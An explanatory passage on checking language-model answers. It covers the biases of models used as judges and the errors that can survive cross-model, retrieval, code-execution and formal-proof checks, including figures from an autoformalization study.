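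Using the second model as a judge creates a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. In tests by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A good second model should therefore be accurate and come from a different family. Tan and colleagues' error detector also worked best with this combination.

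Checks that don't rely on another model's memory fail in different ways:

| Check | What it adds | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Different training and different arbitrary guesses | Misconceptions common in both models' training text |
| Retrieved documents | A record that the model may have forgotten or never seen | Falsehoods in the documents, or a misreading of them |
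| Running code | An exact calculation | A program that solves the wrong problem |
| Formal proof | A check of every logical step | A formal statement that doesn't mean what the user intended |

Retrieved documents should help most with rare facts. One reliable obituary can supply a birthday that no amount of sampling would reveal. For popular misconceptions, a search may return pages that repeat the falsehood, and Lin and colleagues warn that retrieval helps only if a model can avoid unreliable sources. In their later comparison of models, WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a search engine and a text browser, had the best TruthfulQA results but still scored far below humans.

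Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, but only about the statement the software checks. If a model mistranslates a task into formal language, even a flawless proof will prove the wrong statement. Comparing two translations can expose such an error unless both contain it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested whether translating into two differently designed formal languages would make matching errors rarer. On one set of programming tasks, wrong translations agreed 25.2% of the time within a single language and 21.9% across two. On a second set, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using two languages made the errors somewhat more independent, but both translations could still contain the same misunderstanding of a task.
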